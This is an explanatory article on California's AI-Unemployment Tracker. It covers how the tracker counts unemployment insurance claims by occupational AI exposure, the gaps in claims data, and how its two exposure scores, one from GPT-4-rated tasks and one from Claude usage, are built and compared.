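# How California's AI-Unemployment Tracker measures AI-related job displacement

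## What the tracker is and who runs it

The California AI-Unemployment Tracker is a public online dashboard that sorts the state's unemployment insurance claims by how exposed each claimant's last occupation is to artificial intelligence (AI). Unemployment insurance pays a weekly benefit to people who have lost a job through no fault of their own, and a claim is the application that starts the payments. The California Policy Lab, a nonpartisan research centre at the University of California, built the tracker with the Employment Development Department (EDD), the state agency that runs unemployment insurance. The tracker went live on 25 June 2026, and new figures appear every month.

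The state wants early notice if AI begins to put large numbers of Californians out of work. According to the California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026), no existing dataset can definitively identify whether AI caused a particular job loss. The tracker instead compares unemployment claims across occupations. If employers are replacing people with AI, claims should rise faster among customer service representatives and software developers, whose tasks AI can often do, than among truck drivers and nursing assistants.

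### The dashboard

The dashboard plots monthly unemployment claims for three groups of occupations, those with high, moderate and low AI exposure. Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. It does not show whether AI replaced anyone. The tracker uses two exposure scores. One is based on what large language models (systems such as ChatGPT) could do, and the other on how much people use Anthropic's model Claude for the occupation's tasks. The same claims can therefore fall into different groups depending on the score.

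The dashboard shows the number of claims from each group, the group's share of all claims, and the mean exposure score of everyone who filed. If a recession doubled claims from every occupation, the number of high-exposure claims would double, but their share and the mean score would not change. Layoffs confined to exposed occupations would raise all three figures.

Visitors can also split the figures by age, education, gender, industry, race and ethnicity, and region. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) assigns claimants to one of the state's 14 regional planning units by where they live, not where the job was based, so someone who worked remotely from Fresno for a San Francisco company counts towards Fresno's region. Industry means the sector of the last employer, while the exposure score comes from the claimant's occupation. A software developer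 who loses a job at a hospital therefore appears under health care, with the exposure score for software developers.

The chart leaves out two age bands, 16 to 25 and 66 and over, because their small numbers make the lines jump around. Both are in the spreadsheet, which anyone can download. Much of the research on AI and jobs concerns people at the start of their careers, and the youngest of them appear only in the spreadsheet.

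The underlying records begin in January 2017. The trend charts omit March 2020 to January 2022 because the pandemic drove claims so high that all other changes would look flat. The spreadsheet leaves out cells with very few claims to protect confidentiality. Each monthly release comes with a short note. According to the October 2026 note, high-exposure claims fell modestly, within the range of recent fluctuations.

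### The executive order and the launch

The tracker fulfils one of the tasks set out in the State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 21 May 2026. The order's stated aim is to manage possible disruption to the workforce, the education system and the economy while still drawing on the opportunities of new technology. *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), from the California Governor's Office, is less tentative and refers to disruption that AI "will bring".

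Most of the order calls for studies and recommendations. State agencies had 90 days to review the research on AI and the labour market, including possible early warning signals. The order also calls for reviews of training programmes, the law on layoff notices, and severance pay and other support for displaced workers. EDD must report twice a year through the end of 2027 on what businesses say about technology's role in their hiring and workforce decisions.

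The order's seventh item gave EDD 90 days to launch a dashboard showing "AI's impacts on employment across various sectors" using unemployment insurance data, and allowed the department to consult AI companies that had published relevant data. The law firm Duane Morris, in *California State Agencies Ordered to Study the Impact of AI in Employment* (2026), calculated the deadline as 19 August and noted that the order places no new legal obligations on employers. Because companies did not have to tell the state when AI was the reason for a layoff, the dashboard had to use records that EDD already collected for another purpose. It shows claims from exposed occupations, which is much less than the "impacts" specified in the order.

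The tracker launched 35 days after the signing, well before the deadline. Work on it probably began before the signing, since one of the research grants behind the project has a 2025 number. The Policy Lab published a report on the same day as the launch. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide rise in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026, but it did find higher claims in some groups of workers.

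Some accounts date the launch to July, probably because EDD announced the tracker as news in a blog post of 24 July, *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026). The first monthly update was scheduled for about the same time. The release schedule in EDD's *AI and the Labor Market* gives 23 July for that update, while the Policy Lab's gives 24 July. The two schedules agree on all later dates. The October figures were due on 12 November, and the November figures are due on 17 December.

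### Who does what

EDD supplies the records, which it keeps from applications for unemployment insurance. Applicants give their occupation, education, county of residence and other details. The tracker's partner within EDD is the Labor Market Information Division, which also publishes the state's employment statistics.

The Policy Lab designed the method and does all the calculations, using EDD's tabulations under an agreement that sets out permitted uses and privacy and confidentiality rules. The team is at the Policy Lab's Los Angeles site, at UCLA, where economics professor Till von Wachter is faculty director and Ben Hyman is a senior researcher. Both organisations host the dashboard, with a disclaimer that any errors or omissions are the Policy Lab's responsibility and that its research findings do not necessarily reflect the views of EDD's division.

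The tracker is on a government website and responds to a governor's order, but its findings are those of university researchers. Other researchers, at OpenAI and at universities, developed one of the two exposure scores it uses, and Anthropic developed the other, so two companies that sell AI helped develop the scores. Both scores are published, so outsiders can check them.

Four foundations helped pay for the work. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge a grant from the Russell Sage Foundation and support from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, and they thank the James Irvine Foundation and the Woven Foundation for supporting the Policy Lab. They add that the opinions are not those of the funders.

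### What the warning is for

If the tracker gave a warning, the state could direct help to the places and groups where claims were rising. *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026), from the California Governor's Office, lists job-search support, retraining, guidance on health coverage and "other essential resources". The tracker's breakdowns by region and industry help the state target this support, much of which reaches people locally. California has 45 local workforce development boards, which provide job training and employment services, and the state has put nearly $750,000 into an AI strategy for them.

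The researchers are more cautious about what their numbers mean for policy. Hyman told the news site Route Fifty that the findings are "an early signal, not a call for any particular policy response" (*California has started to track AI-related job loss*, 2026). In the same article, Jeffrey Wenger, a senior economist at the research organisation RAND, advised policymakers not to draw strong links between AI and job outcomes, and pointed out that some of the increases in claims appeared while the country was still recovering from the pandemic.

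The state has presented the tool somewhat differently from these descriptions. The governor's announcement introduced it as a way to "monitor and detect AI-related job loss". The Policy Lab's press release, *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026), issued the same day, described an early warning system and said that it was not a definitive measure of AI's effect on jobs. The more modest description fits the data better. It also partly suits the state's intended uses, since a laid-off software developer may need help finding work whether or not AI was the cause. Knowing the cause matters more when the state chooses what to retrain people for, because a change in how the work is done may outlast a slump in the industry.

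### How unemployment insurance works

Every figure in the tracker starts with an unemployment insurance claim, so the insurance rules determine who can appear in it. The federal Social Security Act of 1935 created the programme, and each state runs its own version. Employers fund it through a tax on up to $7,000 of each worker's wages, at a rate that depends partly on how much the programme has paid their former employees.

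EDD's *Unemployment Eligibility Requirements* set out who qualifies in California. Applicants must:

- have authorisation to work in the United States;
- be wholly or partly out of work through no fault of their own;
- be able to work, available for it and looking for it each week;
- have earned enough during a "base period" of 12 months.

People who resign must show that they had a good reason. An employer who fires someone must prove misconduct to defeat the claim.

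The earnings threshold is low. EDD's *Unemployment Insurance Program*, a fact sheet revised in 2019, lists it as $1,300 in the best three months of the base period, or $900 in those months and total base-period earnings of at least 1.25 times what the person earned in them. The base period is normally the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters, so the most recent wages often do not count, although EDD can use the last four quarters for people who would otherwise fall short. Almost anyone who has held a steady job for a year meets the threshold, but a graduate a few weeks into a first job may not.

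The benefit replaces up to half of previous weekly earnings, to a maximum of $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. The first week is an unpaid waiting period. After that, claimants answer questions every two weeks to confirm they are still eligible.

The weekly benefit is half of previous earnings up to a maximum of $450, so anyone who earned more than $900 a week, or about $47,000 a year, gets the same payment. For a developer on a salary of $150,000, that replaces about 16% of earnings. A regular claim pays at most $11,700 in total. The ceiling may discourage many well-paid people from filing, which matters for a tracker concerned with office and technology work. Hyman and colleagues still found that occupations with high potential exposure, which is scored by what language models could do, accounted for 30.3% of claims from 2023 to 2025.

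The tracker counts initial claims, which include new claims and "additional" claims, filed when someone who had gone back to work loses that job and reopens an earlier claim. It does not count how many people are drawing benefits at a given moment, so it measures how many people enter the programme but not how long they stay.

### From AI adoption to a claim

Suppose an insurance company installs an AI system that answers customers' questions. Several things have to happen before this adds one claim to the tracker's high-exposure group:

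1. The company adopts the AI system.
2. It cuts a customer service job as a result.
3. The person who held the job is eligible for unemployment insurance.
4. That person files a claim.
5. The claim form records the person's occupation, and the Policy Lab uses it to assign an exposure score.

The tracker only has data on claims filed and the occupation attached to each one. It does not record whether the employer used AI or whether AI caused the layoff, so both have to be inferred. It also does not count eligible people who lost a job but did not file a claim.

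The tracker can miss someone who loses an existing job because AI does the work. The worker may be a freelancer who doesn't ordinarily qualify for benefits, or may find another job within two weeks and never apply. Someone who does apply may pick the wrong occupation from the list on the form, and EDD does not verify the choice. The Policy Lab also notes that businesses can adopt AI without layoffs and may even hire people to work with it. If the insurance company stops replacing staff who leave, there are fewer jobs for people looking for work, but the decision produces no claim because nobody has been laid off.

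Claims also enter the high-exposure group when AI had nothing to do with the layoff. If a second insurance company loses a large contract and closes its call centre, its customer service representatives file the same forms and receive the same exposure score as the people the first company replaced. The monthly count doesn't distinguish between the two groups. High-exposure claims could therefore rise entirely because of closures like the second company's, or stay flat even though AI replaced some workers, if other layoffs in the same occupations fell.

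## Counting job losses through unemployment claims

EDD keeps its claims records to run unemployment insurance, not to study AI, and the tracker takes over both their detail and their gaps.

### The claims record

Applicants choose their occupation from a drop-down menu. Their choice doesn't affect their payment, which depends on past wages, so they have no financial reason to lie but also little reason to choose carefully. Nobody verifies the answer, so mistakes stay in the data, and random mistakes make the exposure groups look more alike than they are. If 1,000 more software developers than usual file claims and a tenth of them pick a low-exposure occupation by mistake, high-exposure claims rise by 900 and low-exposure claims by 100. The gap between the groups then widens by 800 instead of 1,000.

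The record's personal details, such as age, education and county of residence, describe the applicant at the time of filing. Industry data comes from the employer and arrives later. In the report Hyman and colleagues published in June 2026, most of the data ran to 30 May 2026, but the industry data stopped at the second quarter of 2025.

Each claim belongs to a week that runs from Sunday to Saturday, and the tracker counts it in the month in which that week ends. A claim for the week of 28 June to 4 July 2026 therefore counts towards July, even if the person filed on 29 June. Each month has four or five of these weeks. May 2026 had five and June had four, so a steady flow of claims would look like a 20% fall from May to June. Averaging over three months removes most of this effect.

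The Policy Lab excludes the small share of claims that have no occupation recorded. This distorts the trends little as long as that share stays about the same and is not concentrated in one kind of job. The confidentiality rule that removes cells with very few claims mostly affects small regions and small groups, so adding up the spreadsheet's rows for such a group may give a total that is too low.

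The California Policy Lab also warns that it may revise earlier months as EDD processes late and amended claims. The revisions look small so far. The July 2026 note put the three-month average of high-exposure claims at about 52,800 on the potential measure, and the August note started from the same figure. The September note also repeated the August figure of 52,200.

### Why the researchers chose claims

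Claims data arrive quickly. The October 2026 figures were due less than two weeks after the month ended. Government agencies and economic forecasters already use claims as an early sign of trouble in the labour market.

Claims also include more personal detail than many other sources. Hyman and colleagues point out that earlier studies of AI and jobs often had no direct measure of workers' education, which EDD collects on the claim form. Because the records cover everyone who files, the researchers can divide them by region or education and still have thousands of claims in the larger groups.

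The third advantage is that claims separate layoffs from slower hiring. A company's headcount can fall for either reason, so a rise in claims is better evidence than a fall in headcount that people are losing existing jobs. Claims also register short bursts of layoffs that later hiring would hide in the headcount. However, the tracker cannot detect jobs that employers never fill, where some other researchers have found the clearest signs of AI's effects.

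### New and additional claims

There are two kinds of initial claim. A new claim opens a "benefit year" and sets the weekly payment. An additional claim reopens that claim within the benefit year, after the person has gone back to work and skipped at least one certification (the eligibility questions claimants answer every two weeks).

Suppose a hotel banquet server loses her job in January, when business is slow, and files a new claim. The hotel rehires her in April and lets her go again in September. She reopens her claim, which is still within its benefit year, and EDD records an additional claim. The tracker now contains two initial claims from one person who lost the same job twice.

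Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Unemployment Insurance Claims in California During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that additional claims made up just over 40% of regular initial claims before the pandemic and 57% in late July 2020. Most additional claims came from hotels and restaurants, retail, and arts and entertainment, where employers often lay off and rehire workers. The share was still about 47% in autumn 2021, according to the California Policy Lab's *Analysis of Unemployment Insurance Claims in California* (2021).

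Seasonal work of this kind affects the tracker even when claims from high-exposure occupations don't change. Suppose 50,000 of a month's 150,000 claims come from high-exposure occupations, a share of 33%. If bad weather adds 10,000 reopened claims from cooks and builders, that share drops to 31%. This probably happens in practice. In their technical appendix, Hyman and colleagues find a large dip during 2022 in the difference between high- and low-exposure claims in the San Francisco Bay Area. They think it reflects a relatively high number of additional claims from the low-exposure group before ChatGPT's release in November of that year.

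Some additional claims involve no new job loss. *An Analysis of Unemployment Insurance Claims in California During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) explains that people on reduced hours can claim partial benefits, and that EDD denies payment for weeks in which they earn too much. A denied week, or a late certification by someone working part-time, can trigger an additional claim even though the person has the same job as before.

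The Policy Lab compared initial claims for regular benefits with the number of people who began a period of paid unemployment. From the start of March to the middle of May 2021, there were 1.1 million claims but only 662,630 entries into paid unemployment, so claims overstated the flow of people by 66%. *Increasing Equity and Improving Measurement in the U.S. Unemployment System* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2022) put the overstatement at 42% for March to October 2021, with 2.7 million claims and 1.9 million entries. Most of the gap came from additional claims that led to no payment.

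Those figures come from the pandemic, when unusually large numbers of people were on benefits, and the gap is probably smaller now. But the tracker still uses initial claims, even though von Wachter and another of its authors worked on the research that found this weakness. Initial claims are available sooner, because paid entries can't be counted until people certify and EDD pays them.

New claims have the same problem to a lesser degree. Some people file and then find a job before they certify, and EDD turns others down, for instance because they resigned without a good reason. The tracker's documentation describes its claimants as eligible people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own, but it does not mention removing denied claims. A monthly total of 50,000 high-exposure claims therefore can't be read as 50,000 layoffs.

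### Who is missing

Many people who lose a job never appear in the records, so in this respect the tracker undercounts job losses. These omissions also distort the high-exposure share, raising it when the missing people worked in low-exposure occupations and lowering it when they worked in high-exposure ones.

- People who find another job quickly often do not file. Workers with skills in demand can probably move fastest, so this gap may hide more losses in exposed occupations than elsewhere.
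- Some people do not know about the benefits or wrongly think they do not qualify. They tend to have less education and lower pay, which makes low-exposure claims too few and the high-exposure share too large.
- Self-employed people and gig workers generally do not qualify. If a publisher replaces a freelance translator with AI, the tracker shows nothing, although translators have one of the ten highest potential exposure scores. The effect on the share is unclear because the gap also leaves out delivery drivers.
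- People without legal authorisation to work cannot claim. Many of them work on farms and building sites, so this gap also makes the high-exposure share too large.
- Young workers may not have earned enough to qualify. This hides losses among people in their first office jobs, but also among those in shops and restaurants.
- People who stop looking for work, perhaps to retire or study, have no right to benefits. If AI pushes older office workers into early retirement, the tracker will miss it.

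Gaps that stay constant distort the level of claims much more than the trend. If gig workers were always missing in the same proportion, a rise in layoffs among employees would still show up. A shift from employment to freelance work would be more serious, because the tracker would miss a growing part of the workforce.

Using the tracker, Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in high-exposure claims among younger claimants, although other research found falling employment among entry-level workers in exposed occupations. They say this is not surprising, because younger workers are less likely to claim. Munis (2026) also reports, in the Fortune article *AI job disruption is here*, that recent graduates often don't meet the earnings requirement. The lack of a rise in young people's claims is therefore weak evidence that they are keeping their jobs.

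Bell and colleagues found that during the pandemic, a larger share of unemployed people received benefits in California counties with higher incomes and better broadband access, and a smaller share in counties with more Hispanic residents and more people with limited English. Differences in claims between the Bay Area and the Central Valley may therefore partly reflect who gets through the application process.

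### How many eligible people file

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients* (2023) found that in 2022, 26% of unemployed people who had worked in the previous 12 months had applied for benefits. This is the source of the frequent news claim that about three-quarters of unemployed people do not apply. More than half of those who had not applied thought they were ineligible, and many of them may have been right, since the survey includes people who resigned.

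A similar problem affects the recipiency rate, the number of people on benefits divided by the number of unemployed. Chiarenza's *Why don't more out-of-work people receive unemployment insurance?* gives a national rate of 28% for 2025. Cramer and Nunn caution in *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* (2026) that this rate does not measure take-up, the share of eligible people who claim. The unemployed include people who resigned, earned too little to qualify or have used up their benefits.

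Take-up is much higher than 28%, although estimates vary. *Firms and Unemployment Insurance Take-up* (Lachowska, Sorkin and Woodbury, 2022) used Washington State's wage and benefit records from 2005 to 2013 to identify people who had probably lost their jobs in a way that made them eligible, and found that about 45% of them claimed benefits. The St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026) used a national household survey from 1996 to 2016 and found higher rates. California was in the middle three-fifths of states, which puts its average take-up between about 60% and 73%.

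Wage records show that a job ended but not why, so the Washington sample probably includes some people who resigned and were not eligible for benefits. The survey relies on what people remember and report. Both datasets are at least ten years old. On either estimate, at least a substantial minority of eligible Californians do not file, and possibly more than half.

For the tracker, it matters more whether people in exposed occupations file less often than others. Research on pay mostly suggests that better-paid workers are more likely to file, contrary to the common objection that well-paid office workers have savings, severance pay and good prospects, and so don't bother with a benefit of $450 a week. Lachowska and colleagues found that the lowest-paid tenth of workers were about 20 percentage points less likely to claim than people in the middle of the pay range. Employers contested low-paid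 workers' claims about twice as often, and workers were less likely to file if their employer contested many claims. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a Columbia University professor who has studied the question, told Munis that people with more education and higher earnings are much more likely to apply.

*Barriers to Benefits* (McQuillan and Moore, 2026) reports an experiment that helps explain why some people do not file claims. The researchers identified about 50,000 people in Washington State who had probably lost a job but had not claimed benefits, and sent letters about unemployment insurance to roughly 41,000 of them. The letters raised the application rate by 1.4 percentage points, or 85%, compared with people who received no letter. Some letters added that benefits depend on work history, not financial need, and that employers had paid taxes to fund them. This message increased applications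 mainly among higher-paid people, which suggests that embarrassment keeps some of them from claiming.

However, the experiment left out the people the objection is about. McQuillan and Moore excluded everyone from the information and finance industries and anyone who had earned more than $40 an hour, about $83,000 a year for full-time work, partly because high earners are more likely to live on savings or severance pay. Washington's benefits were also far more generous than California's, with a maximum of $1,019 a week at the time. A software developer has less than half as much to gain from filing in California, so high take-up among well-paid people in Washington may not mean high take-up there.

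### Do people in exposed occupations file?

Hyman and colleagues answer the objection with data on which occupations claims came from. On the potential measure, high-exposure occupations accounted for 30.3% of initial claims from 2023 to 2025, moderate-exposure occupations for 39.6% and low-exposure occupations for 30.2%. On the observed measure, the shares were 38% for high exposure, 49% for moderate and 13% for low. The researchers conclude that workers in exposed occupations use the programme widely and that claims are a suitable place to look for AI-related job loss.

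They also divide new claims in each group by education. The table uses the potential measure.

| Education | Low exposure | Moderate exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 67.4% | 44.6% | 22.7% |
| Some college | 22.9% | 30.5% | 28.4% |
| Bachelor's degree | 5.6% | 16.2% | 32.3% |
| Master's degree or PhD | 0.8% | 5.0% | 13.7% |
| Not recorded | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

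People with at least a bachelor's degree made up 46% of the high-exposure group and about 6% of the low-exposure group. Graduates do file, and those who do mostly come from exposed occupations. But 51% of high-exposure claims came from people without a bachelor's degree. The high-exposure group includes customer service representatives and many kinds of clerk, for whom $450 a week may be close to half their pay. Their claims are weak evidence of whether developers and financial analysts file.

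Exposed occupations can also have a large share of claims when their filing rate is low. Suppose people in these occupations file 30,000 of a month's 100,000 claims, or 30%. There could have been 37,500 eligible people laid off, of whom 80% filed, or 100,000, of whom 30% filed. To calculate the filing rate, the researchers would need to know how many eligible people in each occupation lost their jobs, but the claims records include only those who applied.

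The size of the share also depends on the cut-off. The technical appendix describes the high-exposure group as the top 25% of claims, while the Policy Lab's FAQ describes it as the top 25% of occupations. If the researchers had ranked claims, the group's share would be close to 25% however often its members filed, but if they ranked occupations, the share depends heavily on how many people work in each one. The share is 30.3% on one measure and 38% on the other, even though both use the same claims.

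The figures rule out the extreme version of the objection, that people in exposed occupations hardly ever file. The potential measure shows around 50,000 high-exposure claims a month, more than enough to make a large change visible. There is also more direct evidence: after six layoffs that employers attributed to AI, an estimated 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. It is still unclear whether the best-paid exposed workers file less often than other people.

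The tracker could still detect a rise in layoffs if few laid-off workers filed claims, as long as the share who filed stayed constant. If half of laid-off workers in exposed occupations always filed, a 10% rise in layoffs would produce a 10% rise in claims. But a change in the filing rate could be mistaken for a change in layoffs. People are more likely to claim when they expect a long job search, so a weak market for office jobs could raise the filing rate. If it rose from 50% to 55%, high-exposure claims would rise by 10% even if layoffs stayed the same.

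## Scoring occupations by what AI can do and is used for

The Policy Lab sorts the claims using two published sets of occupation scores. One measures potential exposure (what language models could do), and the other measures observed exposure (how much people use Claude).

### How O*NET describes an occupation

Both scores start from O*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It breaks each occupation into tasks, usually described in one sentence each. For example, one of an online merchant's tasks is to e-mail customers to confirm completed transactions. Workers rate how important each task is to their job on a scale from 1 to 5, and trained analysts review the answers. O*NET also marks each task as "core" or "supplemental".

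Scoring tasks makes sense because AI can often do part of a job and not the rest. A language model can draft a teacher's worksheets but can't supervise the playground. The approach depends on the task list describing the job fairly, but some of what makes a person good at a job may not be on any list. O*NET also changes slowly, so it leaves out new tasks that AI creates.

### Potential exposure

For the potential score, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Each task gets one of three ratings:

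- 1 if a language model alone could cut the time the task takes by at least half;
- 0.5 if the same saving would need extra software built on top of the model;
- 0 if neither would save that much time.

The quality of the work must stay the same, meaning the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped. AI can still be useful for a task rated 0, since a time saving of 40% also gets that rating.

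An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task ratings. Hyman and colleagues describe each task's weight as its importance divided by the total importance of all the occupation's tasks. They illustrate the calculation with invented figures for online merchants and for gambling cage workers, who exchange casino chips for cash.

| Occupation | Task | Importance | Task rating | Contribution to score |
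|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online merchants | Record sales | 5 | 1 | 5/9 × 1 = 0.56 |
| Online merchants | Execute sales | 4 | 1 | 4/9 × 1 = 0.44 |
| Gambling cage workers | Record sales | 5 | 1 | 5/15 × 1 = 0.33 |
| Gambling cage workers | Execute sales | 5 | 0.5 | 5/15 × 0.5 = 0.17 |
| Gambling cage workers | Log phone calls | 5 | 0 | 5/15 × 0 = 0 |

Online merchants score 1 and gambling cage workers 0.5. The cage workers score lower because some of their work, such as handling chips, is physical. All three of their tasks have the same importance here, so the weights make no difference. If logging phone calls had an importance of only 2, the cage workers' score would rise to 0.63.

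The California Policy Lab's FAQ gives an approximation when it says that a score of 0.5 means AI could affect about half of a job's tasks. The share can be higher. Cage workers score 0.5 although AI could affect two of their three tasks, and an occupation in which every task needed extra software would also score 0.5.

The half credit for tasks that need extra software greatly affects the results. The 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs*, which the tracker cites, estimates that language models alone could affect more than half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs. Counting current and likely future software raises that share to just over 46%.

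Exposure, as Eloundou and colleagues define it, covers both AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one.

### Checking the method against the original paper

The tracker's technical appendix differs from the 2023 paper on how the ratings were made. According to the appendix, people rated every task-occupation pair, ChatGPT gave a second opinion, the majority view decided the rating, and ChatGPT broke ties. In the 2023 paper, people rated 2,087 broader "work activities" and only some of the tasks, while an early version of GPT-4 rated every pair.

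The human raters mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. Online merchants and cage workers share the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions," so one rating of it could not separate the two occupations. The appendix's example does separate them, which would require ratings of individual tasks.

Eloundou and colleagues also reported the human and GPT-4 scores side by side and treated the human ones as their main results. With the half credit included, people and GPT-4 agreed on about 66% of ratings.

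The weights also differ. In the 2023 paper, core tasks counted twice as much as supplemental ones. The researchers tried O*NET's importance ratings in a side analysis and found no significant change, so this difference probably matters little. The "beta" method that the appendix cites refers to the half credit, not to importance.

The tracker appears to rely mainly on GPT-4's ratings, though this is an inference from the published tables, because Hyman and colleagues do not release the ratings behind each score in the appendix. The human raters gave no occupation a score above 0.84, but the tracker's ten highest scores range from 0.88 to 1. Mathematicians score 1 in both GPT-4's ratings and the tracker.

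If the inference is right, GPT-4 produced most of the scores for how useful AI models are in each occupation. It scored occupations slightly higher than people did, with an average of 0.34 against 0.30. That alone would matter little, because the tracker sorts occupations by rank, but differences in the order are more serious. Survey researchers came first in the human ratings but were not in GPT-4's top five, and the reverse was true of mathematicians.

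### Observed exposure

The observed score draws on *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed one million conversations between Claude and people with free or paid individual accounts. Claude removed conversations unrelated to any occupation's tasks, then matched each of the rest to a single O*NET task by working down from 12 broad categories to 474 narrower ones and finally to the tasks themselves. The researchers dropped tasks with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five users. They checked 150 examples by hand and judged 86% of the final matches acceptable.

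One of the tracker's two scores depends on about a week of conversations just before Christmas. Handa and colleagues took their figures for tasks and occupations from conversations dated 16 to 23 December 2024, and used the January data in other parts of their study. Hyman and colleagues give the dates of the conversations more broadly, as December 2024 and January 2025.

To score an occupation, the Policy Lab takes each task's share of Claude conversations, divides it by the number of occupations that have the task, and adds up the results. Suppose 60% of Claude use was for recording sales, 30% for executing sales and 10% for logging phone calls. Online merchants and gambling cage workers share the first two tasks, so each occupation gets 30% for recording sales and 15% for executing them. Only cage workers log phone calls, so they get the full 10%. Cage workers therefore score 0.55 and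 online merchants 0.45, the reverse of their order on the potential score.

The division rarely matters, because 98.6% of tasks belong to only one occupation. Many occupations have similar tasks that are worded differently, which is a bigger problem. A request to correct a report could match a task of proofreaders, editors or technical writers, but Claude has to pick one, and the request counts only toward that occupation.

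The observed score also doesn't account for how important a task is or how many people do the job. If workers in two occupations use Claude equally heavily, the larger occupation will tend to have the higher score.

### Where the scores disagree

Hyman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between the two scores, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Replacing the observed score with the share of an occupation's tasks that have any Claude use raises the correlation to 0.63. The two scores can differ widely, as they do for some of the ten occupations with the highest potential scores.

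| Occupation | Potential exposure | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 100% | 0.36% |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 97.5% | 0.04% |
| Correspondence clerks | 96.4% | 0.36% |
| Court reporters | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Computer programmers | 95.0% | 6.16% |
| Database administrators | 92.3% | 1.18% |
| Telephone operators | 89.5% | 0.00% |
| Data entry keyers | 89.3% | 0.02% |
| Statistical assistants | 89.1% | 3.35% |
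| Interpreters and translators | 88.0% | 0.62% |

The appendix labels the fourth occupation "Media and Communication Workers", probably by mistake. Its code, 23-2091, belongs to court reporters in the 2010 occupational classification that the tracker uses, and GPT-4's score for court reporters was almost identical to the fourth occupation's score.

Proofreaders and programmers have nearly the same potential score, but programmers' observed score is about 150 times higher. Some of that gap reflects real differences in use, but the method probably adds to it, since there are far more programmers than proofreaders and Claude may have matched much of the proofreading it did to other occupations.

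Statistical assistants are the oddest case. Their tasks account for 3.35% of Claude use, more than half the share for programmers' tasks, although California employed only about 300 statistical assistants in 2021. Most of those conversations must have come from students, analysts and others who wanted help with statistics. Handa and colleagues point out that a conversation about an occupation's task does not mean the user works in that occupation.

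### What an observed score means

The observed score is an occupation's share of all Claude use. The worked example gives scores as fractions, 0.45 and 0.55, but the published scores appear to be percentages. The cut-off for high observed exposure is 0.107. If that were a fraction, an occupation would need 10.7% of all Claude use to reach it, and even programmers, with 6.16%, would fall short. The appendix also plots the logarithm of the observed score on an axis that runs up to 2. If the score were a fraction, it couldn't be greater than 1, so its logarithm couldn't be above 0.

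The observed score appears to be a percentage of Claude use, though Hyman and colleagues do not state the unit. If so, the FAQ's explanation that 0.5 means about half of a job's tasks cannot apply to it. An observed score of 0.5 would mean that the occupation's tasks account for half of one percent of Claude use. That is about four times the average, which is roughly 0.125% if O*NET's roughly 800 main occupations share 100% between them.

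It also means you can't subtract one column of the table from the other. The observed scores have to add up to 100%, so they would be just as low if people used Claude for every task in every occupation. Hyman and colleagues suggest that the low scores show that AI use is well below its potential, though they also note that the measure is relative and does not show how far AI has spread.

For the same reason, the score can't show a general rise in AI use. If everyone used Claude twice as much for the same things, no score would change. If programmers alone doubled their use, every other occupation's score would fall, even though people in those occupations used AI as much as before.

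### Ratings from 2023 and the AI of 2026

The potential ratings date from early 2023, when ChatGPT ran on the GPT-3.5 family of models. AI systems can now use browsers and office software to complete work that takes several steps. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024.

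In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rated the tasks again for systems of this kind. Seven AI models used recent news articles and research to judge 18,796 task-occupation pairs from a newer edition of O*NET. The researchers then adjusted the results towards actual Claude use.

Some occupations' scores changed substantially. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. Court reporters, who are probably in the tracker's top ten, fell from 0.96 to 0.21. Scores fell most for occupations that involve physical work or live interaction.

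The average score fell from 0.345 to 0.245. Six of the seven newer models rated tasks 1 at least as often as GPT-4 did, but all seven gave fewer tasks half credit, the rating for tasks that depend on software that would still have to be built. GPT-4 gave that rating to 41% of tasks, and the newer models gave it to between 12% and 24%. The study changed the models, the instructions and the evidence at the same time, so its results don't isolate the effect of progress in AI.

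For the tracker, the order of the occupations matters more than the average score, and the order changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the old and new scores. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, found a similar pattern when they gave nine AI models the same instructions and British job tasks. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model, but the rank correlations between models were 0.74 to 0.92.

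This supports the Policy Lab's decision to group occupations by rank and is a reason not to read much into any particular score. The models could still all share the same mistakes. Most occupations would probably stay in or near their current group if the Policy Lab used newer ratings, but a few, such as court reporters, might not.

### Whose conversations count

The observed score is newer, but it covers only users of Anthropic's Claude. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations in Handa and colleagues' data. The data exclude people who did the same work with ChatGPT or a specialist legal tool. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that if Claude's users are concentrated in software, the score will reflect Anthropic's market rather than the spread of AI.

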